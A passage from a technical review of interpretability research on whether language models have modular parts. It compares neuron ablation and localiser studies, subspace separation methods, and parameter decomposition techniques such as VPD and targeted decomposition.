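The type of intervention matters even more. Activations from the altered prompt remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also replaced each activation with its average. The loss within each domain shrank from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language, from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. The damage was still selective, since other domains lost only about 0.6 points. But the model kept most of each ability without these neurons' usual contribution, so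 other neurons must be able to support much of each ability.

A larger lesion had more visible effects. The researchers set 5 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons to zero, then asked the model how a rubber band would be affected by being left in a hot car. It gave correct physics in faulty English when it lost its top language neurons, and wrong physics in good English when it lost its top physical-reasoning neurons. This is a single example, but it illustrates the double dissociation.

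### Whether the prompts explain the result

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which might be why they share neurons. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by several measures of how similar their prompts were. The best measure, based on the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, half the score from grouping the tasks by shared neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, although this effect was much smaller for sentence meanings than for the other measures.

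These controls don't account for similarities between the answers. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, and the researchers measured activations just before the model produced its answer. Csordás and colleagues had found that whether a network shares weights between tasks depends largely on whether the tasks have the same inputs and outputs. Some of the overlap within a domain could therefore come from producing similar answers.

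Another control used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times as high as overlap between them, but this fell to 1.6 times when the researchers left out the language tasks. They concluded that the divisions among kinds of reasoning appear only in models that can reason. The control does show that the prompts alone do not produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so attribution patching had little to trace, however the model's neurons were organised.

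### Separate neurons for languages but not for subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for specialised neurons in three smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They began with four academic areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each MLP neuron they measured M_d, its average activation on questions from area d, ignoring minus signs. They then calculated how much of its activity belonged to each area:

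share_d = M_d / (M_1 + M_2 + M_3 + M_4).

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent for every area. To reach 60 per cent for one area, it must be 4.5 times as active there as it is on average in the other three. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models exceeded 60 per cent, and in each model 99 per cent of neurons had no share above about 39 per cent. Although no neuron came close to being reserved for one subject, a probe could identify the subject of a question from the network's activity more than 85 per cent of the time.

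The researchers then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares for one area, and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 in the targeted area and by 0.031 to 0.076 in the others, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. "Weakly selective" would be a more accurate description of this pattern than "flat", the word Armstrong and colleagues use in their abstract, because accuracy fell up to 2.4 times as much in the targeted area as in the rest.

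The results were quite different for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 60 per cent. Removing the top 2 per cent of neurons for one language raised the model's average loss when predicting text in that language by 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models. A rise of one nat typically divides the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 2.7. The average change for the other languages was never more than 0.06 nats in either direction.

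Armstrong and colleagues also emphasise that the groups of neurons for different languages hardly overlap, with a Jaccard index below 0.3 per cent. This is weak evidence of separation, because a neuron's shares add up to 100 per cent, so a high share for one language leaves little for the rest. Even two random groups of this size would overlap by only about 1 per cent. The groups for academic subjects also barely overlapped, yet removing them did not cleanly separate the subjects. The selective damage is stronger evidence that languages have separate neurons.

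Armstrong and colleagues give conflicting figures for how concentrated these neurons' contribution is. In their introduction, they write that 2 per cent of neurons account for about 94 per cent of the greatest damage they could cause to a language, but in their results section the average is 72 per cent. The lower figure is more plausible, because even Chinese in the 7-billion-parameter model, one of the most concentrated cases, reaches only 91.6 per cent.

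### Code neurons and arithmetic

Removing the code neurons also made the models worse at arithmetic word problems written in English. On 150 problems, they scored 16 to 24 percentage points lower than after removing random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on code neurons rather than English neurons.

This comparison exaggerates the effect for the smallest model. Removing random neurons happened to raise its score from 30.7 to 36.0 per cent, while removing code neurons lowered it to 18.7 per cent. That is 17 points below the score with random neurons removed, but 12 points below the undamaged model's. The 3-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama, also did worse without its English or Chinese neurons than without random ones, by 13.3 and 10 points respectively, so the code neurons were not the only ones that mattered.

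Still, removing code neurons did the most damage to arithmetic in all three models. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that mathematics shares many more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. The two teams used different methods on different models, which makes this one of the better-supported findings in the area.

### Whether grammar has its own circuit

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguished getting the form of language right from using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. The human brain handles these largely in different networks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle used ten main tasks to test whether five language models, with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, have a similar division.

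They compared circuits, which are sets of components and connections that can perform a task when everything else in the network receives misleading input. To find a circuit, they ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP layers by their estimated effect on the answer. They then kept as few of the top connections as they could while recovering at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. This measure, called faithfulness, is

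F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0),

where m is the full model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit working normally, and m_0 is the performance when the entire model receives the altered prompt.

The circuits for different tasks about linguistic form had a median overlap of only 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent between tasks about form and tasks about use. If grammar had its own circuit, the form tasks should share many connections. Every circuit included all of its model's MLP layers, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". Excluding the connections common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap across all pairs of tasks only slightly, from 11 to 10 per cent.

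Running one task's circuit on another task showed the division more clearly. A circuit for one task about form typically recovered 11 per cent of the model's performance on another task about form. When the two tasks came from different groups, the typical figure was 1 or 5 per cent, depending on which group the circuit came from. These figures are small, but a clustering algorithm that used them put all the tasks about form together. The results may differ from the overlap figures because overlap counts every connection equally, even if a few shared connections account for most of the performance.

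Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, reached a more positive conclusion about grammar. The two results are compatible because Kryvosheieva and colleagues concentrated on agreement, whereas Hanna and colleagues also included tasks such as knowing that a rose is a flower. Five of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study involve agreement. How unified "language" looks therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers choose to represent it.

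### A method from brain scanning

Neuroscientists often find a specialised brain region with a localiser, which compares activity during two similar tasks, only one of which uses the ability being studied. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the units whose activity differed most between the two.

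Removing the top 1 per cent of these language units severely impaired the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", an undamaged model continues "jumps over the lazy dog". The five models in the examples still did so, with at most small errors, when the researchers removed random units instead. One of them produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its language units. Removing just 0.125 per cent of the units caused a large drop on language tests across ten models.

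The same method found units that mattered specifically for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for social inference in only four.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language result shows specialisation. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and merely storing those activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A localiser that selects neurons by large differences in activity is likely to include these neurons, whatever their function, while a random sample will mostly miss them. A fairer comparison would use random neurons with equally large activations. Armstrong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by excluding the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall.

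Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, examined the weaker results for reasoning in 16 models with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters, five of which also processed images. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. For social reasoning, they compared stories about a person with an outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. (This tests reasoning about other people's beliefs, which is a separate matter from whether the model has beliefs of its own.)

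Removing the top 1 per cent of units did not cause significantly more damage than removing random ones. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most active ones. Removing the units from the mathematics localiser also harmed performance on the social tasks more than removing the units from the social localiser did.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Parameters | What the researchers compared | How they chose the parts |
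|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 billion | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | Academic subjects, languages and code | Average activity |
| Hanna and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | Linguistic form and use | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 3 to 90 billion | Mathematics and social reasoning | Difference in activity between two kinds of prompt |

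Model size does not fully explain the differences between the studies. Four of the six models in Han and colleagues' study were also among those in which Jamaa and colleagues' localisers failed, so for those four the difference in results must come from the tasks or the methods. Separation between domains also did not increase steadily with size among Han and colleagues' models, though all six may already have been large enough for it to appear. Size may still explain why the smaller models in the other two studies showed less separation.

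AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues measured the output of each transformer block, so their units are individual coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates have no special role, and setting one to zero erases whatever earlier layers wrote there. Their localisers might therefore make abilities look mixed even if they are perfectly separate in the model. Han and colleagues instead used neurons inside the MLP layers, which are better candidates for the model's parts.

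Armstrong and colleagues' measure, average activity, would miss a neuron that is moderately active on every subject but determines the answers in only one. Attribution patching might find that neuron, but it gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on both prompts in a pair. It therefore tends to leave out neurons that many tasks share, which makes the remaining parts look more separate.

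The results of Han and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues may appear to conflict mostly because they counted different amounts of the network. Their figures for overlap among language tasks are not far apart, at 9.9 and 15 per cent. They differ more on the overlap between language tasks and other kinds of task, which is 1 per cent for Han and colleagues and 11 per cent for Hanna and colleagues. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, whereas Hanna and colleagues measured circuits, which must include enough of the network to perform the whole task. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to the top 5 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them, close to Hanna and colleagues' figures. The close match is partly luck, because Han and colleagues counted neurons and Hanna and colleagues counted connections. But both sets of results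 would make sense if a small number of specialised neurons worked together with a much larger shared network.

Another difference is between tasks and topics. Multiple-choice questions about biology and history require much the same work, which is to understand the question, recall a fact and choose a letter. Working out a sum and inferring how someone feels are different kinds of work. A network could therefore have separate parts for different kinds of work but not for different subjects, much as Plato and Aristotle's faculty of judgment deals with every subject. I find this the most natural explanation of why Armstrong and colleagues found no subject neurons. However, their study also differs from Han and colleagues' in method and model size, so the existing results cannot confirm it.

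### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

One experiment could test most of these explanations together. Researchers would write passages about biology and history, and follow each with a question about grammar, arithmetic, a physical outcome or someone's feelings. Every question would have a yes-or-no answer, so that similar answers could not explain shared neurons. They would select one set of MLP neurons by attribution and another of the same size by average activity, then use the same interventions on both. The Qwen2.5 models would be a good choice, because Armstrong and colleagues have already studied one with 1.5 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues two, with 32 billion and 72 billion.

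Suppose researchers disrupt the neurons for arithmetic questions about biology. If the network is organised by kind of work, it should also get worse at arithmetic questions about history, but not at grammar questions about biology. If it is organised by subject, the reverse should happen. If researchers find a division only when they use attribution, the method of selecting neurons explains much of the disagreement. If they find one with both methods, but only in the larger models, the division depends on model size.

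This would still not explain why specialised neurons develop. Armstrong and colleagues think they form only where the training text divides into groups with different tokens, as Chinese and English do. Biology and history share most of their vocabulary, so training on either adjusts many of the same weights. But they did not vary any model's training data, and they relied partly on assumptions about what that data contained. Most of the neurons for Spanish and Chinese are in the final layers, so they might instead be separate because they help produce different words.

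Han and colleagues suggest almost the opposite cause. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require applying logic, physics and an understanding of people's motives to the same text. They think separate neurons keep these processes from interfering with one another and let the network improve at one without getting worse at another.

Training small models from scratch could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would teach each model two skills, varying whether the skills use different vocabularies and whether the same text ever requires both. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the skills should come to rely on separate neurons only when their vocabularies differ. If Han and colleagues are right, the skills should come to rely on separate neurons even when they share the same texts and words.

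## Separating functions that share the same neurons

Experiments that remove whole neurons can miss a division of labour. Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons reserved for biology or history, yet a probe could identify a question's academic area from the same models' activity. The models might handle biology and history with different patterns of activity across the same neurons. An experimenter would then have to remove one of those patterns, rather than whole neurons, to impair performance in one subject without affecting the other.

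Neuroscientists say a neuron has "mixed selectivity" if it responds to several features of a task or to combinations of them. Mixed selectivity is common in transformers. As a very small example shows, a network can have mixed selectivity and still be modular, though many researchers have taken it as evidence that transformers are not modular.

### Two signals in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons carries two signals, a = 3 and b = 1. It stores a along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and b along the direction (1, −1)/√2. The activations of the two neurons are then

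3 × (1, 1)/√2 + 1 × (1, −1)/√2 = (4, 2)/√2 ≈ (2.83, 1.41).

A later layer can recover each signal by multiplying each activation by the corresponding entry in that signal's direction and adding the products. This gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for a and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 for b.

If we remove the activity along the first direction, the later layer reads a as 0 and still reads b as 1. If we remove the activity along the second direction instead, it reads b as 0 and still reads a as 3. This is a perfect double dissociation, although both neurons carry both signals. Setting the first neuron to zero disrupts both signals, because the later layer then reads a as 1 instead of 3 and b as −1 instead of 1. Someone who saw only this last result might conclude that the network had mixed the signals inseparably.

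The two directions in this example are at right angles, so rotating the axes is enough to separate the signals. Suppose instead that the layer stores a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1). With the same values, the activations are (4, 1). Removing everything along a's direction leaves (0, 1), which has lost part of b's pattern. A rotation cannot fix this because it does not change the angle between the two directions, but a skewed map can. Subtracting the second activation from the first turns (4, 1) into (3, 1), with one signal in each coordinate. We can then set the first coordinate to zero and reverse the subtraction to get (1, 1), which is b's complete pattern.

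Even this can fail when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The layer uses directions that overlap slightly, which works well enough if only a few features are active at a time. But three features represented by two neurons cannot each have their own coordinate, and any linear operation that completely removes one feature will disturb at least one of the others. Functions that share neurons may therefore separate perfectly, partly or not at all.

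### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these possibilities into a test. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The first block should carry what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. There are three versions of the test, which allow Q to do progressively more:

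1. A permutation only reorders the neurons. If this works, each function has neurons of its own.
2. A rotation can mix neurons but preserves all lengths and angles. If this works, the functions occupy subspaces at right angles to each other.
3. A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space, as long as it does not stretch some directions too much more than others.

For a pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a simple readout could perform task A from the first block alone and task B from the second block alone. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero, reversed Q and let the network continue.

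They scored the results with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. Negative values count as zero.

One set of experiments used recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each time step. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report on whichever one a cue indicated. Undamaged, they were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion to 50.8 per cent and on colour to 83.6 per cent. Removing the colour block reduced accuracy on colour to 55.8 per cent and on motion to 84.6 per cent. The intended drops were therefore 0.364 and 0.314, the unintended ones were 0.036 and 0.026, and the score was

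0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

This result is better than it looks because guessing would be right half the time, which limited the score to about 0.37 unless a lesion pushed the network below chance. Only the bounded linear map achieved this separation, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

The same networks show why relying on a probe is risky. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, which accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. But removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent. The separation became clear only when they gave each function about 15 of the 256 dimensions.

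Another set of recurrent networks learned eleven tasks each. Saha and colleagues concentrated on two dissimilar tasks, pointing in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks whose neurons used different non-linear functions. Softplus turns negative total inputs into numbers near zero, while tanh squeezes every total input into the range from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, the activity of 74 per cent of neurons varied at least three times as much during one of the two tasks as during the other, compared with only 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

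| How the researchers divided the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The first row sorts neurons by how strongly each favoured one task. Searching for a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Anyone who had lesioned neurons in the tanh networks would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks were inseparable.

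### Whether the map creates the separation

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that doesn't matter in the network itself. Saha and colleagues also saved the version of each map that gave the strongest dissociation during training, which favours high scores. They ran several controls to address this.

For each of ten motion-and-colour networks, the learned map was compared with 100 random maps that stretched the space exactly as much but in different directions. The learned maps had an average score of 0.261, and the random maps 0.0009. New maps trained with the correct answers shuffled averaged 0.010, so flexibility alone does not produce the learned maps' score.

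They also tried pairs of tasks that overlap. One pair was comparing two stimuli and comparing them after a delay. Another was comparing stimuli with and without a distraction to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, no score exceeded 0.052 in the softplus networks or 0.002 in the tanh networks. These results show that the method can fail, but they are weaker evidence about how tidy the networks are. Anything a network needs to compare two stimuli, it also needs to compare them after a delay, so even the most orderly network could not show a double dissociation. The results also mean that a network has no single list of modules that we could read off from one such score, since comparing stimuli is separable from one task and not from another.

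In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the leftover block also reduced accuracy, to about 72 per cent on both tasks. The two functions therefore relied on a shared part as well as their separate ones.

Together, the controls are good evidence that the recurrent networks depend on separate subspaces. This evidence depends on the lesions, because a map that only sorted the activity neatly would not predict which task a lesion impairs.

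### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a map to these subspaces on about 3,900 sentences, each matched with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of the same grammatical form. For example, a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes has the same form as one about dolphins navigating by echoes. Training pulled paraphrases together in the meaning subspace and sentences of the same form together in the syntax subspace.

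They then tested retrieval by finding a new sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace and checking whether these shared its form or its meaning. In Pythia-410M, a small public language model, the syntactic subspace was better than the semantic one at finding sentences of the same form. Its relative advantage on the closest match was 94 per cent with a bounded linear map, 85 per cent with a rotation and 33 per cent with a permutation. The semantic subspace's advantage at finding paraphrases was 66, 67 and 16 per cent, respectively.

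This shows that the two kinds of information are in different places, but not that the model uses them separately. The abstract describes syntax and semantics as dissociating under ablation, but the experiments did not remove anything from a language model or test whether its output changed. Saha and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that behavioural tests are still needed. Such tests matter because, in their own recurrent networks, information that was easy to read along one direction made almost no difference to behaviour.

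The paraphrases also tended to share words with the original sentences, so the semantic subspace may partly reflect vocabulary. A stronger test would remove each subspace while the model runs. Removing the syntactic subspace should impair the model's choice between "is" and "are" but not between "whale" and "teapot", and removing the semantic one should do the reverse.

The controls for language are also weaker. Saha and colleagues tested random labels on an image classifier in which they had separated a picture's content from its artistic style, and the separation disappeared. They also found that content and style barely separated in ResNets, a family of image classifiers, even with the right labels.

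### Weights as sums of simple pieces

Saha and colleagues' method requires researchers to name two functions in advance. With parameter decomposition, researchers instead try to split a network's weights into pieces, each with its own function, and only afterwards work out what those functions are.

The method has gone through three main versions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original. Each component can be as large as the whole network, so APD needs far too much memory for large models. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, 2025) uses much smaller components and tests them with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds ablations chosen to do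 as much damage as possible. VPD was the first version to decompose a whole language model.

The pieces in SPD and VPD are rank-one matrices. Each has a direction V that it reads from and a direction U that it writes to. Given an input x, it computes how much of x lies along V and writes that amount along U:

output = (V · x) U.

A layer's weight matrix W is approximately the sum of its pieces:

W ≈ U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + U_3V_3ᵀ + …

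Take the two signals stored along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 again, and suppose a layer doubles a and leaves b unchanged. Its weight matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces, with the rows of each matrix in brackets:

[1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5] = [1, 1; 1, 1] + [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].

The first piece doubles a and ignores b, while the second copies b and ignores a. All four weights in the original matrix contribute to both functions, much as every weight in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A contributed to many propositions. But if we subtract the first piece from it, we lose a and keep b.

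Unfortunately, we could also split the same matrix into its top row and its bottom row, which are rank-one pieces too, and neither row deals with one signal alone. There are infinitely many such divisions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for one that meets four requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights. An extra piece for each matrix makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
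2. On any one input, the network needs as few pieces as possible.
3. On any one input, every selection of pieces that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the full network.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible. Being rank one is part of this, and training also penalises pieces that the network needs too often.

The last penalty is there because a rank-one piece can still perform two functions. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that some pieces did one thing when the input pointed along V and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way.

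The method can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so in principle it can handle superposition. Several pieces may belong to one larger mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group them but seldom needed it, because most pieces already made sense on their own.

### Random and adversarial ablation

The third requirement matters most. During training, an auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength. The researchers can set the pieces with an importance of 0 to any combination of strengths from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same.

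Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be easier, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the score, so both are important by the stricter standard.

A worse problem is that a decomposition could be entirely fake. For each input in the training data, someone could invent a piece that produces the right output and claim that the network needs only that piece for that input. They could then add a final piece so that all the pieces sum to the original weights. This decomposition would be extremely sparse and would reproduce every output, but it would be only a table of answers. It would fail only if some of the supposedly unneeded pieces were switched back on, because they would interfere with the piece that was supposed to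 be enough.

SPD looked for such interference by setting the unneeded pieces to random strengths, but random changes tend to cancel out. For example, if half of 100 supposedly unneeded pieces each raise a word's score by 1 and the other half each lower it by 1, random strengths will typically shift the score by about 3. Keeping the first half and removing the second will shift it by 50. VPD searches for damaging combinations like this by repeatedly adjusting the strengths in whatever direction makes the output worse, and it trains the pieces so that these combinations do less damage.

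### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method could have used 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token, or 2.1 per cent.

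The number of pieces the method uses does not seem to depend on how many the researchers allow. In a separate comparison, they ran it with half, one, two and four times the usual capacity, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, counting only those active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders, a rival method that approximates a layer with a larger and simpler network, used more parts whenever more were available.

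The pieces reproduce the model's predictions imperfectly. The original model had an average loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss was 2.72 with every piece at full strength, 2.84 with the unneeded pieces at random strengths, and 2.94 with only the pieces rated above zero in importance. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8 per cent of its training compute, and 2.84 after 26.9 per cent.

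The decomposition was also only partly robust to adversarial ablation, because ablating some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changed the outputs a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change from the original model's outputs using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320, by which point the outputs barely resembled the original model's.

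Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition must survive every attack. An adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from parts of the network that have no real role in the prediction, so requiring complete robustness would rule out some decompositions that seem right. They say they do not know how much robustness is enough.

### Jobs that several attention heads share

The pieces did not match the model's built-in parts. Bushnaq and colleagues examined the second-layer matrices that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to, and found that every piece in them spanned more than one of the layer's six heads.

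One pair of pieces makes heads attend to recent tokens. The model needs one of them on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the other on 99.8 per cent, and their effect is strongest over short distances. When the researchers removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Labelling only the strongest of these heads as the module for looking back one token would have missed most of the other heads' contribution.

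Another pair of parts detects phrases such as "it is". One part responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and the other to "it". The verb part is strongly active on most such verbs, but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier. Sorting parts by average activity would miss this difference. The detector is also rather crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

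### How the model predicts "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a few predictions through the whole network. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Their search, in which an adversary varied the other pieces, found 150 pieces that this prediction needed.

Two pathways contribute most. In one, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing one piece at the end of this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that could follow it. One piece in the first pathway also responds to scientific writing, so even these pieces can have more than one function.

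When the researchers repeated the search without an adversary, they found only six pieces, nearly all from these two pathways. With only those six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, above the original 0.586. But when an adversary varied the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" if everything else is inactive, but the real model also has to suppress other predictions, which takes many more pieces.

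Csordás and colleagues' masks could mislead in the same way, and Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much research aimed at finding small subnetworks. Their own larger set is also incomplete, since an adversary could reduce its probability for "her" to 0.443.

The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" gave 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces for the princess sentence, 95 also appeared at the same position in the prince sentence. These included some that respond to the verb, but not the ones that carry femaleness. The two predictions therefore share most of their pieces, and the ones that differ can be identified. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that "his" is its default.

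### An edit made by hand

If a piece does one job, someone who understands it should be able to change that job. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face, but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They kept the reading direction of one piece and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

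They compared the manual edit with the usual approach of training a small adjustment to the same matrix. Trained on 947 examples, the adjustment had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both on nearby text and on text in general. Trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects on nearby text but more in general. The manual edit does show that the piece works roughly as they thought, but it is not the best way to change the model. They chose the example because it looked easy, and they describe it as cherry-picked.

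### A network that would not come apart

VPD cannot neutrally test whether networks are modular, because it assumes that they are and its training rewards pieces that fit the assumption. Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms, or does not use them to the same extent, on every input. They write that without modularity in this sense, decomposing a network into separate functional units would be impossible.

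The assumption could still be wrong for a particular network. If every output depended on all the weights together, the second and third requirements would conflict, and the method would have to either keep most of the pieces on for every input or use only a few and reproduce the outputs badly. Other warning signs would be a number of pieces that grew with the available capacity, or pieces that each did many unrelated jobs. The first requirement can't reveal a failure, because the extra piece in each matrix always makes the total correct.

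By these standards, the 67-million-parameter model divides into pieces fairly well but not cleanly. It needs few pieces at a time and their number is stable, but using only the selected pieces loses a good deal of accuracy, and a determined adversary can break the decomposition. We cannot tell how much of these shortcomings is due to the network and how much to the method, which depends on a difficult search that may not find the best division.

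Filan and colleagues tested networks with shuffled weights when they looked for clusters of neurons, and the same check would help with VPD. If a shuffled network of the same size also needed only a few per cent of its pieces at a time, we could infer little from sparsity about what training had produced.

Another check is to repeat the decomposition from different random starting points. For the full model, matching pieces from two runs had an average similarity of about 0.5 in both their reading and writing directions, where 1 would mean identical. Some of this disagreement can be harmless. If a mechanism is too complex for one rank-one piece, it can be split into several pieces in many ways, and two runs may divide it differently.

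Even a perfect decomposition would establish only a modest kind of modularity, in which different pieces matter on different inputs. It would not show that any piece is encapsulated. It also would not establish propositional modularity, because a piece that helps to complete emoticons, for example, is not a belief.

### Decomposing only the part of interest

Full decomposition takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduces a version that finds only the pieces a model needs for chosen inputs. It trains on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the model can use only the small pieces. On ordinary text, it can also use a large catch-all piece that contains everything else.

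The ordinary text is essential because without it, the pieces can reproduce the model's behaviour on the chosen inputs but have arbitrary effects on anything else. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text, removing any of the pieces also disrupted unrelated text.

In one experiment, they looked for everything that the same 67-million-parameter model uses to predict CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence on other languages was at least 2. In English, it tended to repeat "the".

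Removing all 1,638 pieces would affect more than the model's CSS, because many of them also contribute to other kinds of text. But some were highly specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python code. Removing pieces like this made the model worse at CSS with little effect on other languages. The model's CSS ability therefore depends on both specialised and shared pieces. Han and colleagues' results on neurons in much larger models are consistent with this.

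Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model that had memorised "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", the lines Python programmers conventionally write to load two popular software libraries. The method found 248 pieces, some of which mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. The researchers could erase either completion by removing pieces that mattered only for that library, with almost no change to how the model handled ordinary text.

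They then swapped the writing directions of the numpy and pandas pieces in two places, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Predictions for most other text hardly changed, even where the model was about to write "np" or "pd" for an unrelated reason. Training had not prepared the pieces for this swap, so its success is good evidence that they correspond to something in the model. However, these are memorised strings, which are much easier to change than a fact that the model can express in many ways.

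### Pieces that depend on the data

In the smaller model, two runs from different starting points on the numpy and pandas lines gave very similar reading directions and slightly less similar writing directions. The researchers also compared separate runs on each line with a joint run on both. Of the 77 pieces in the joint run, 69 had a close match in at least one of the separate runs, including 32 that seemed to serve both lines.

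But in the full decomposition of the same model, the same two lines activate 1,708 pieces. A targeted run can merge pieces that always work together on the chosen inputs, because nothing in those inputs distinguishes them. The number of parts a network appears to have therefore depends on the inputs researchers use. They can sensibly ask whether two particular functions separate, but to answer that they need to include inputs that use one function without the other.

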